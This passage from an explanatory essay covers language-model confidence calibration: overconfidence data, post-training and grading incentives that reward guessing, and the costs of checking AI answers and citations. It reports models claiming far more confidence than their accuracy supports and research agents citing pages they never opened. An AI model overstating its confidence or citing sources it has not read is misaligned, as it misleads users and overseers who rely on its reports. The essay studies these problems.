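ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the Brier scores with 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and reports 25% every time. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. This comparison is too harsh, because a guess that is wrong three times in four is easier to forecast than an answer that is right about two times in three. The last column of the table, calculated from each accuracy, gives a fairer comparison. It is the score a model would get if it knew its average accuracy but nothing about individual answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and the volunteer beat that mark by a wide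 margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matches it, so whatever its confidence revealed about individual answers, its miscalibration cancelled out.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on a task closer to office work than multiple-choice questions are. The models acted as agents, using software tools to search documents and answer 41 questions about an invented collection of finance and insurance papers. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the clean condition and the whole collection in the buried condition. Each model attempted every question three times in each condition and gave its confidence from 0 to 100.

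OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported between 90% and 100% confidence in all 123 of its clean-condition answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. The error rate was therefore 17.1%, more than eleven times the 1.5% implied by its average confidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers with confidence in the same range. Its confidence in those answers averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right.

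| | Clean: confidence | Clean: right | Buried: confidence | Buried: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 85.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 97.6% | 85.6% | 97.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

The three models with the highest average confidence were the least accurate in this band, while the three whose confidence averaged about 94% were close to calibrated. Claude Fable 5's confidence was less reliable at lower levels. It gave 20 clean-condition answers a confidence between 80% and 89%, and only 13 of them were right. Its calibration error over all clean-condition answers was about 0.05 by Sánchez's figures, compared with 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

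The gaps are probably somewhat smaller than they look, because the grading software rejected some right answers. For example, it could reject "$8.4M" when the expected answer was "$8.4 million". Sánchez found that accepting such equivalents would change 46 answers, about 3% of the total, from wrong to right. Two of the 41 questions were defective, and another required a detail it didn't ask for, which three of the six models never supplied. Sánchez still found many confident wrong answers under every scoring method, but with so few questions, the exact gap for any one model is uncertain.

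Grading errors are a general problem in this research because a correct answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and inspected every answer the grading software had marked wrong. The software had rejected "Hazell" because the official answer was "James Hazell", and another official answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles when he won eight.

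After Meyer and colleagues corrected right answers that had been marked wrong and dropped one disputed question, measured accuracy rose from 88% to 91.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek Flash. Calibration error was then only 0.048 for Claude and 0.029 for DeepSeek, and AUROC was 0.937 and 0.956. These figures may slightly overstate the models' performance, because the researchers didn't look for wrong answers marked right. They are also based on only eight errors by Claude and nine by DeepSeek.

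### Why models are overconfident

A chatbot starts as a base model, which is trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and much of the miscalibration arises at this stage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised calibration error, as measured from token probabilities, by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format raised calibration error by another 2.7 points.

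The chat format matters partly because the models gave higher confidence to answers that appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's reply, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with a scale from "very low" to "very high". With percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model.

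The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and many were ones the model wouldn't have chosen. The experiment therefore shows a bias but doesn't measure how overconfident the models are in normal use. An easy way to reduce the bias may be to ask the model for its confidence in an answer as though the user had written it.

One likely reason post-training does this is how developers grade models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance scores, however small *p* is. Developers choose training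 methods and models partly by these scores, and so favour models that guess.

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. This is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, guessing is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

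Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions and included the scoring rule in the prompt. With penalties for wrong answers equivalent to 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero on average, so they would have done better if they had never answered. A calibrated model that followed the rule would have answered only when it could expect to gain points, so a negative score is a sign of overconfidence.

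They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and decline to answer if the two replies conflicted. Without a scoring rule in the prompt, this cut errors in all four models but also cut accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would reject it. Under a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI had reported calibration for GPT-4.

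The people who rate answers during training are another cause. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to score well with the reward model. Zhou and colleagues found that one public reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with expressions of certainty, and −1.86 to hedged ones. They also found that models used more hedges than expressions of certainty before this training and fewer afterwards.

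The bias in the ratings themselves was smaller. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters favoured plain statements over both. Zhou and colleagues found that readers take a plain statement as a sign of certainty, so this preference has much the same effect as favouring explicit certainty.

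Both explanations account better for answers that sound certain than for the confidence levels models report. A model could guess whenever it was unsure and still report 30% confidence when asked, and that number would not affect its score on a test that graded only the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Jixuan Leng and others that comes closer to explaining these levels. It found that reward models often give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are right.

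Better incentives would not remove every error. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplified assumptions, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Task, wording and discrimination

The same model can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 after publicly registering their plan of analysis. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science questions.

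To vary only difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked each model to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state its confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true probabilities from official life tables, so the result didn't depend on grading. Average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the true chance was 92.0%.

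Confidence fell on harder questions, but by less than accuracy did, so an average such as "nine points overconfident" depends heavily on how many hard questions the test contains. Similarly, in Sánchez's audit, burying the documents lowered the accuracy of answers that Muse Spark 1.2 marked 90% or higher by about seven points, but hardly changed its confidence in them.

The stated confidence of models that reason at length before answering tracked question difficulty much more closely than that of other models. On the life-expectancy questions, its average correlation with the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

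Calibration is worst when very small models attempt hard tasks. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, on difficult ten-option questions. Accuracy was between 16% and 29%, and the confidence the models reported was 60 to 78 points higher. Reported confidence was also 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the models' token probabilities, so the token probabilities were a better indication that answers might be wrong. On easier tasks, neither measure was consistently better calibrated.

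Rewording a request for a model's confidence can change the number it gives. Meyer and colleagues kept each trivia answer fixed and asked the model for its confidence again in equivalent ways, such as asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The numbers moved by 4 to 8 points on average. If a user checked every answer with a stated confidence below 80%, the rewording would change the decision on 4% to 9% of answers.

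Well-calibrated numbers also don't guarantee that a model's wording matches its accuracy. Meyer and colleagues obtained well-calibrated figures from Claude Sonnet 5 by asking for them, but people seldom ask, and without a number they can judge the model's confidence only from its wording. The 2026 studies measured numbers, graded labels and token probabilities, whereas the 47% error rate that Zhou and colleagues found concerned wording and came from models that are now three years old.

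Research mathematics provides the sharpest contrast between calibration and discrimination. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis and forecast its chance of settling each one, with 50% as the minimum. The researchers removed 13 that had already been solved or were faultily stated. The model worked on the other 87 until the start of September and settled nine (10.3%) with computer-checked proofs. Its average forecast had been 61.7%, which implied about 54 successes. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

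The design made overconfidence more likely. The model kept only problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of success, which favours problems whose chances it had overestimated. It was also forecasting whether future work would succeed rather than judging an answer it had already produced.

Even so, the forecasts were useful. The AUROC was 0.714, meaning that a conjecture the model settled had a higher forecast than one it failed to settle about 71% of the time. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate, and some of them shared a method of proof.

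These forecasts were about 51 percentage points too high on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence in the document test was about 16 points too high. Yet a mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, whereas an analyst with 123 answers all marked between 90% and 100% would have little to help her decide which to check.

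## Why miscalibration alone does not settle the question

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence of 98.5% in the document test implied an error rate of 1.5%, but the true rate was 17.1%. Even so, some readers would have been right to skip checking these answers. Skipping a check can also be a mistake, even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

### When miscalibration changes the decision

Suppose the analyst gets her spreadsheet formulas from a model with the same confidence and the same accuracy. Her test still takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. She would lose 10 minutes to an error in a rough estimate, 60 minutes to one in a monthly report and 250 minutes to one in a budget.

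| Use of the formula | Loss from an error | Break-even error rate | Net saving from a test if 1.5% are wrong | Net saving from a test if 17.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimate | 10 min | 25% | −1.9 min | −0.6 min |
| Monthly report | 60 min | 4.2% | −1.3 min | 6.2 min |
| Budget | 250 min | 1% | 1.0 min | 32.2 min |

She should skip the test for the rough estimate and run it for the budget, whichever error rate is true. The model's overconfidence leads her to the wrong choice only with the monthly report, where she expects a test to waste 1.3 minutes but it would save 6.2.

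Miscalibration therefore changes the right decision only if the break-even error rate lies between the error rate the confidence implies (here 1.5%) and the true error rate (17.1%). Even if grading mistakes had inflated the 17.1% figure and the true rate were 13%, all three decisions would stay the same.

Even inside that interval, the harm can be tiny. The average loss from wrongly skipping a check is *d* × *L* × (true error rate − break-even error rate), which approaches zero as the two rates converge. Rereading the formula in a monthly report catches only 20% of errors and has a break-even error rate of 16.7%. An analyst who wrongly skips that check loses about three seconds on average.

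Underconfidence leads to too much checking. If a model reports 90% confidence but is right 97% of the time, the analyst will test every formula in the monthly report, spending two minutes on each test to save an average of 1.4 minutes.

A weakness of the interval argument is that it treats each check as a separate decision. A reader who has time for only some checks has to rank them, and miscalibration can put them in the wrong order. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the answers it marked 90% or higher. Someone with answers from both Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol would check Claude's first, because their stated error rate is higher (5.5% against 1.5%), but GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were wrong more than three times as often.

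### Recalibration by the reader

A reader who records which answers turn out to be right can correct the miscalibration herself. If 102 of 123 answers stated with about 98.5% confidence were right, she can treat later answers at that confidence as 82.9% likely to be right. The analyst would then test the formulas in the monthly report and the budget, and use the rough estimates without checking them.

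People can learn to make this kind of correction without keeping records. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answer.

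One group had an overconfident AI that was right half the time. The best rule was to accept its answer only if its confidence was above about 75%. In the first ten of the 50 trials, these participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers and judged it correctly 55% of the time. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and judged it correctly 87% of the time. Another group had an AI that was more confident when it was wrong, and 44% of that group never learned to use its confidence.

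The experiment made learning easy. Participants got feedback after every trial, whereas a reader who skips a check may never find out that an answer was wrong. Li and Steyvers also set the confidence levels for right and wrong answers so far apart that an ideal judge could have been 97% accurate, and participants needed only to find the right cutoff.

All 123 of GPT-5.6 Sol's document answers had confidence between 90% and 100%, so they offer no useful cutoff. Recalibration doesn't help. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used a standard method that divides the raw scores behind a model's token probabilities by a single number, and notes that this leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. The same problem can affect models that are well calibrated on average. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse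 Tasks* (2026) reports datasets on which an AI's confidence overlapped heavily for right and wrong answers.

Even after recalibration, the analyst loses time if the model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose all 123 answers are formulas for monthly reports, and 21 are wrong. Her best policy is to test them all, which takes 246 minutes and saves 1,008. If she could have identified the 21 wrong ones from the model's confidence, 42 minutes of testing would have saved as much. If the formulas are for rough estimates, her best policy is to test none and lose 210 minutes to errors. Testing just the 21 wrong ones would have taken 42 minutes and saved 168.

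She may have another way to decide which answers to check. Sánchez classified the document questions by the number of linked look-ups, or steps, they were designed to need. GPT-5.6 Sol got none of its 24 answers wrong on two-step questions, 2 of 27 on three-step questions, 12 of 51 on four-step questions and 7 of 21 on five-step questions. A reader who could roughly count the steps could judge which answers to check better than she could from the model's confidence. The 24 correct two-step answers came from only eight questions, each asked three times, so they don't show that two-step answers never need checking.

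### What calibration guarantees

When the stakes are high, skipping a check can be a mistake even if the model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model reports 98.5% confidence in a formula for the budget. The chance of error is 1.5%, which is above the 1% break-even rate, so the analyst should test the formula even though 98.5% sounds safe.

A defender could narrow the claim to readers who compare the stated chance of error with their own break-even rate. A known result supports this version. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if anyone who relies solely on them can act as though the probabilities were true without "swap regret". Swap regret is how much a person could have gained by consistently choosing a different action whenever a particular forecast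 appeared.

Their example is a weather forecast that gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and an 80% chance on the other half. Someone who carries an umbrella only on the 80% days makes the right choice 80% of the time. She will sometimes get wet, but no other fixed response to the two forecasts would be right more often. The same holds for a reader who accepts or checks answers according to calibrated confidence.

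This guarantee depends on two conditions that often fail. The confidence must be calibrated for the kind of answers she gets, and she must have no other evidence of whether an answer is correct.

### Averages and weak areas

A model that marks every answer "95% sure" is calibrated if 95% of its answers are right. But it may be right 99% of the time on four fifths of questions and 79% of the time on the rest, since 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 79% = 95%.

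The analyst now uses this model for formulas where an error would lose her 25 minutes, so testing saves time only when the error rate is above 10%. She goes by the stated 5% and skips every test. Out of 1,000 formulas, 200 are in the weak area, and 42 of those are wrong. Testing the 200 would take 400 minutes and save 840, so she loses 440 minutes by relying on calibrated confidence.

The average can also make her check too much. For monthly reports, she would test everything because the stated 5% is above the break-even rate of 4.2%. On the 800 formulas in the strong area, she would spend 1,600 minutes to save 384.

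A defender might reply that this model is miscalibrated after all, since its confidence is 16 points too high in one area and four points too low in the other. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that this reply is hard to assess because calibration depends on how cases are grouped. By their definition, a model's confidence in a case must equal the average frequency in that case's group. If there is one large group, a model can be calibrated by reporting the overall average every time. Finer groups make the requirement stricter, and choosing the groups is known as the reference class problem.

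The defender can save the claim by making the groups finer, but they should be no finer than the reader could have recognised before acting. The analyst can ask for calibration by type of formula if she can tell the types apart. If every factual question had its own group, calibrated confidence could only be 100% for a right answer and 0% for a wrong one. Every wrong answer that a reader accepted because of high confidence would then count as miscalibration. The claim would be true, but it would have become outcome-graded reliance, the standard it was meant to replace.

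Confidence that is reliable in one group can be unreliable in another. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested models that choose from a list of options, such as which department should handle a customer's message, and return a probability for each. For one of these models, Jev, they used English messages to set a confidence threshold above which 95% of its decisions should be right. They then applied the threshold to 51 other locales, most of which use other languages. The 95% accuracy held in eight of them. These models are not chatbots, but a chatbot's user faces the same problem if the developer measured calibration on questions unlike hers.

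### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove, in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, that even a perfectly calibrated AI can leave a reader unable to make the best decisions if the reader becomes more willing to accept an answer as either their own confidence or the model's rises. This way of deciding seems sensible, since readers often have their own opinion of an answer before they see the model's confidence.

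In an invented example, an employee asks a model 1,200 questions about the accounts of her company, which has some unusual accounting rules. She doubts an answer whenever she suspects that an unusual rule applies. When one does apply, the model reports 90% confidence if it takes the rule into account and 96% if it overlooks it. A check takes three minutes and catches every error, and an error would lose her 20 minutes, so the break-even error rate is 15%.

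| Model's confidence | Employee's view | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Doubts | 100 | 10 | 10% | Accept |
| 90% | No doubts | 100 | 10 | 10% | Accept |
| 96% | Doubts | 100 | 22 | 22% | Check |
| 96% | No doubts | 900 | 18 | 2% | Accept |

The model is calibrated, since 180 of the 200 answers marked 90% are right, as are 960 of the 1,000 marked 96%. The employee's own judgement is also informative, since 84% of the answers she doubts are right, compared with 97% of the others. But the best policy is to check the answers she doubts only when the model gives the higher confidence, 96%.

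Few people would think of that policy. If she goes by the model's confidence alone, she accepts everything and loses 1,200 minutes to errors. If she checks every answer she doubts, checks and errors together take 1,160 minutes. She can't do better than this unless she sometimes trusts an answer less because the model is more confident. The best policy takes 1,060 minutes.

The theorem applies under these conditions:

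- The outcome and the decision each have two possibilities. Here the answer is right or wrong, and the employee accepts or checks it.
- Accepting is better if the answer is right, and checking is better if it is wrong. Checking a wrong answer must also be at least as good as checking a right one, which is true here because the check catches every error.
- The AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, and outcomes are at least as favourable, on average, when the user's own confidence is higher.
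- The user considers both kinds of confidence and never becomes less willing to accept when either one rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call such a user rational.

They prove that in infinitely many situations of this kind, every such user falls short of the best policy. They don't show that such situations are common, and in many others combining the two kinds of confidence works well. Their use of "rational" is also narrow. Someone who had the table above could rationally follow the best policy, but a reader would be unlikely to discover it.

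Their remedy is to calibrate the AI's confidence separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the model would take the 1,000 answers it had marked 96% and instead report 78% on the 100 that the employee doubts and 98% on the other 900. She could then check everything below 85% and get the best result. But the model would need information about her doubts before it reported its confidence, and a chatbot has that information only if she provides it.

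*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) used a card game with 703 people to test whether this kind of alignment matters in practice. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers varied which cards participants saw so that participants' own confidence was better aligned with the AI's in some groups than in others.

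When participants first guessed the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up choosing the likelier one. Recalibrating the AI to suit the worst-aligned group improved that group's results by only about two points. The experiment supports the idea that calibration alone is not enough, though a card game with deliberately skewed evidence is very different from checking a chatbot's answers.

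Alignment also makes a good policy easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show that with perfect alignment, a user needs to learn just one cutoff in the AI's confidence for each level of her own confidence. Without it, she may have to learn the right decision for every combination of the two. Their result doesn't require checking a wrong answer to be as good as checking a right one, so it also covers checks that miss some errors. But it assumes that the user learns the outcome every time, and she often doesn't when she accepts an answer unchecked.

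### Mistaken trust and unreasonable trust

A user who takes GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence at face value has a false belief, but the belief may still be reasonable. If she has no record of past answers, no published calibration results and no reason to doubt the stated confidence, using its formula in a monthly report without testing it may be the best decision on her evidence, even though she bears the loss if the formula is wrong.

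Whether she should have looked for more evidence depends partly on how often she uses the model. For one formula, learning the true error rate would save her about six minutes, so an hour of research would be a waste. For 123 formulas, it would save her nearly 13 hours. Even if she thought there was only a one in ten chance that the model was this overconfident, the expected saving would be about 76 minutes, enough to justify the hour of research.

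There is a good case for blaming the developer. A developer can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers and publish the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, but developers rarely do this. Without those results, each user would have to discover the gap by checking answers herself. The loss also falls on someone other than the developer. Sánchez points out that the person who signs a report answers for it, while the model faces no lawsuit or disciplinary action.

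Li and Steyvers argue that if people can't correct for miscalibration, developers need to make calibration a priority, possibly at the expense of accuracy. If people can, developers could tolerate more miscalibration, but the experiment offers only limited support for doing so because it made learning so easy.

But developers can't know how much an error would harm each user, or guarantee calibration in every field. Meyer and colleagues warn that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised subjects and that people may trust a precise number too much even when it is accurate on average. They recommend using confidence to decide where to focus verification, not as a guarantee of truth. Users can also notice some warning signs without any data. They would be suspicious of a colleague who was at least 90% sure of all 123 of her answers, and they should be suspicious of a model that does the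 same. By late 2026, lawyers have had ample opportunity to hear that chatbots invent cases. It is harder to expect such awareness from a farmer whose chatbot has given him good advice for a year.

Someone who has heard only that models tend to be overconfident still has to decide what to do about it. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) propose assuming a limit on how far off the predictions could be, then choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. In their example, a doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 5%, and one patient's predicted risk is 4%. If the prediction could be far enough off, the doctor should treat this patient, because treatment helps someone who needs it 19 times as much as it harms someone who doesn't.

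The analyst can apply the same reasoning to a formula for the monthly report. The model's confidence implies a 1.5% chance of error, but suppose she thinks this could be off by as much as ten percentage points. If she skips the test and the true rate is 11.5%, she loses an average of 3.5 minutes. If she runs the test and the true rate is zero, she wastes two minutes. She should run it, because the possible loss from skipping is larger. If she thinks the confidence could be off by only five points, she should skip it, and the decision changes at about seven. This rule is cautious because it ignores how likely the worst cases are, but under it a vague warning can make a check worthwhile before anyone has measured the model's error rate.

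The interval argument also helps divide the blame. If the analyst skips the test on a budget formula, the developer's misleading number is no excuse, because even a 1.5% chance of error called for a test. If she skips it on a rough estimate and the formula is wrong, accurate confidence would have led her to the same decision. The overconfidence can have caused her decision only for the monthly report, where an accurate number would have led her to run the test. The developer's share of the blame there is largest if she had no reason to doubt the number, and smaller if she had seen good evidence that it was too high.

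## What a check costs and what it catches

Whether the analyst should check a formula depends on the check as much as on the model. The 80% catch rate of her formula test was an assumption, and most catch rates measured for real checks are well below that.

### Explanations a reader can verify

Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation of its answer improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Reading the explanation may seem like an easy check, but even one that faithfully describes the AI's reasoning can fail to help the person verify the answer.

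Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only that answer has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, she can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall much more quickly than she could find a route herself. If it crosses a wall, she has caught a faulty explanation, but the maze may have another route, so she still has to look for one. The drawing is also little use for a harder question, such as which of three exits is closest. For that, Fok and Weld expect she would need the shortest route to every exit.

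The same kind of explanation can be enough to verify one AI answer but not another. Fok and Weld compare two answers that come with highlighted text. One says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so, so the reader only has to read that sentence to check the answer. The other classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights show why the AI chose "positive", but the reader has to read the whole review to find out whether it was right.

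Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier studies of people making decisions with AI help. In 24 of them, the explanations did not let people check the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, people with AI help did not outperform both the unaided person and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five results, the explanations did let people check the answer, and people with AI help outperformed both in all five.

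The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already known when they did so. The table also dates from 2023, before current models. Many of the systems in it predicted things like income or whether a defendant would reoffend, and no explanation could let someone verify a prediction about the future.

A later experiment supports the argument. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to work out professions from short biographies with an AI's help. About half also saw the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted. The highlights made people less likely to accept a wrong answer when the profession was easy to tell, but this benefit disappeared as the decisions got harder, when people most needed a check.

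### Memory, rereading and opening the source

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured what readers catch when a chatbot gives explanations and sources. In the study, 308 people each answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented chatbot, and half of these answers were wrong. The chatbot's answers included an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

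| What participants had | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |
| Sources shown but not opened | 24.2% | 25.2% |
| Sources opened | 37.0% | 18.3% |

Explanations made people agree with the chatbot more often, both when it was right (from 67.2% to 78.2%) and when it was wrong (from 78.2% to 82.8%). Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%.

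The top row shows how well memory works as a check, since participants who saw only the answer had little else to rely on. They rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, partly because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly.

Memory is a much better check on something the reader witnessed. A clinician who was at the appointment can compare the draft note with what happened. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note in simulations, and omissions were particularly hard to spot because the reviewer had to notice something that wasn't there.

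Kim and colleagues' experiment also suggests what rereading catches. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. The one about Brazil gave "yes" as the answer but put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. They usually missed the contradictions, and most of the wrong answers had none to find.

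Opening a source worked better. People who opened no sources rejected about a quarter of the answers whether they were right or wrong, so they weren't telling them apart. People who opened at least one source rejected wrong answers twice as often as right ones, and spent 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 for those who opened none. The extra minute was associated with catching about 13 more of every 100 wrong answers. If an error would lose the reader an hour, spending that minute breaks even when about 13% of answers are wrong.

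This figure is rough, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. The calculation also ignores correct answers that participants would have rejected if they hadn't clicked. Still, the figure is far below the 95% catch rate assumed for a lawyer who looks up a citation. Finding the relevant sentence on a web page and drawing the right conclusion from it is harder than finding out whether a case exists.

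### Citations that few people open

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened any of the sources. People probably click even less in everyday use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview, the AI summary that Google puts above its search results.

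In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. These students clicked on references more, but still not often. The highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT, and average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

People describe themselves as more careful than the browsing data suggests. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and only 39 said they never verified answers. Reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common checks they reported. Both results can be right, because someone who opens one source in a hundred does verify answers some of the time.

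If opening a source takes a minute and a wrong answer about a film's running time would do no harm, it is rational not to open it, so a low click rate doesn't show that people are careless. The mistake is to treat an unopened citation as a check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the replies. Citations raised trust, even when the researchers had taken them at random from other people's questions. Participants hovered over the citations to look at them for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%).

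This trust is easier to defend with human writers than with AI systems, because a person who cites a source has presumably read it and risks being caught misreporting it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) tracked which pages several AI research agents opened while writing reports. Claude Opus 5.5 opened between 0.2% and 2.3% of the pages it cited, depending on the set of questions, and OpenAI's Sol opened between 16% and 30%. The agents took most of their citations from lists of search results.

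A chatbot that cites sources more often isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 gave citations in 97.8% of its answers about the news and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

The time it takes to check a source also depends on the kind of source. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) examined 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. Between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims lacked support in the cited video, depending on which of three AI judges assessed them. Many of the unsupported claims added a precise detail that the video never mentioned. A reader can search a web page for a figure in seconds, but might have to watch a whole video to be sure the figure isn't there.

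### Checks that share the model's mistakes

A check catches more errors if it can be right when the model is wrong. For example, the analyst can run the model's formula on rows whose totals are already known. The spreadsheet calculates the result independently of whatever caused the model's mistake, so the test misses only errors that those rows don't trigger, such as a failure on blank cells.

Searching independently can be nearly as good, and it was among the most common checks in Warren and colleagues' survey. But a search is less independent than it used to be, because the results may include an AI summary, and a person who reads only that summary has consulted another language model. About 18% of the Google searches that Chapekis and colleagues studied produced an AI Overview, and the English prosecutor's nonexistent case reportedly came from an AI response to a search.

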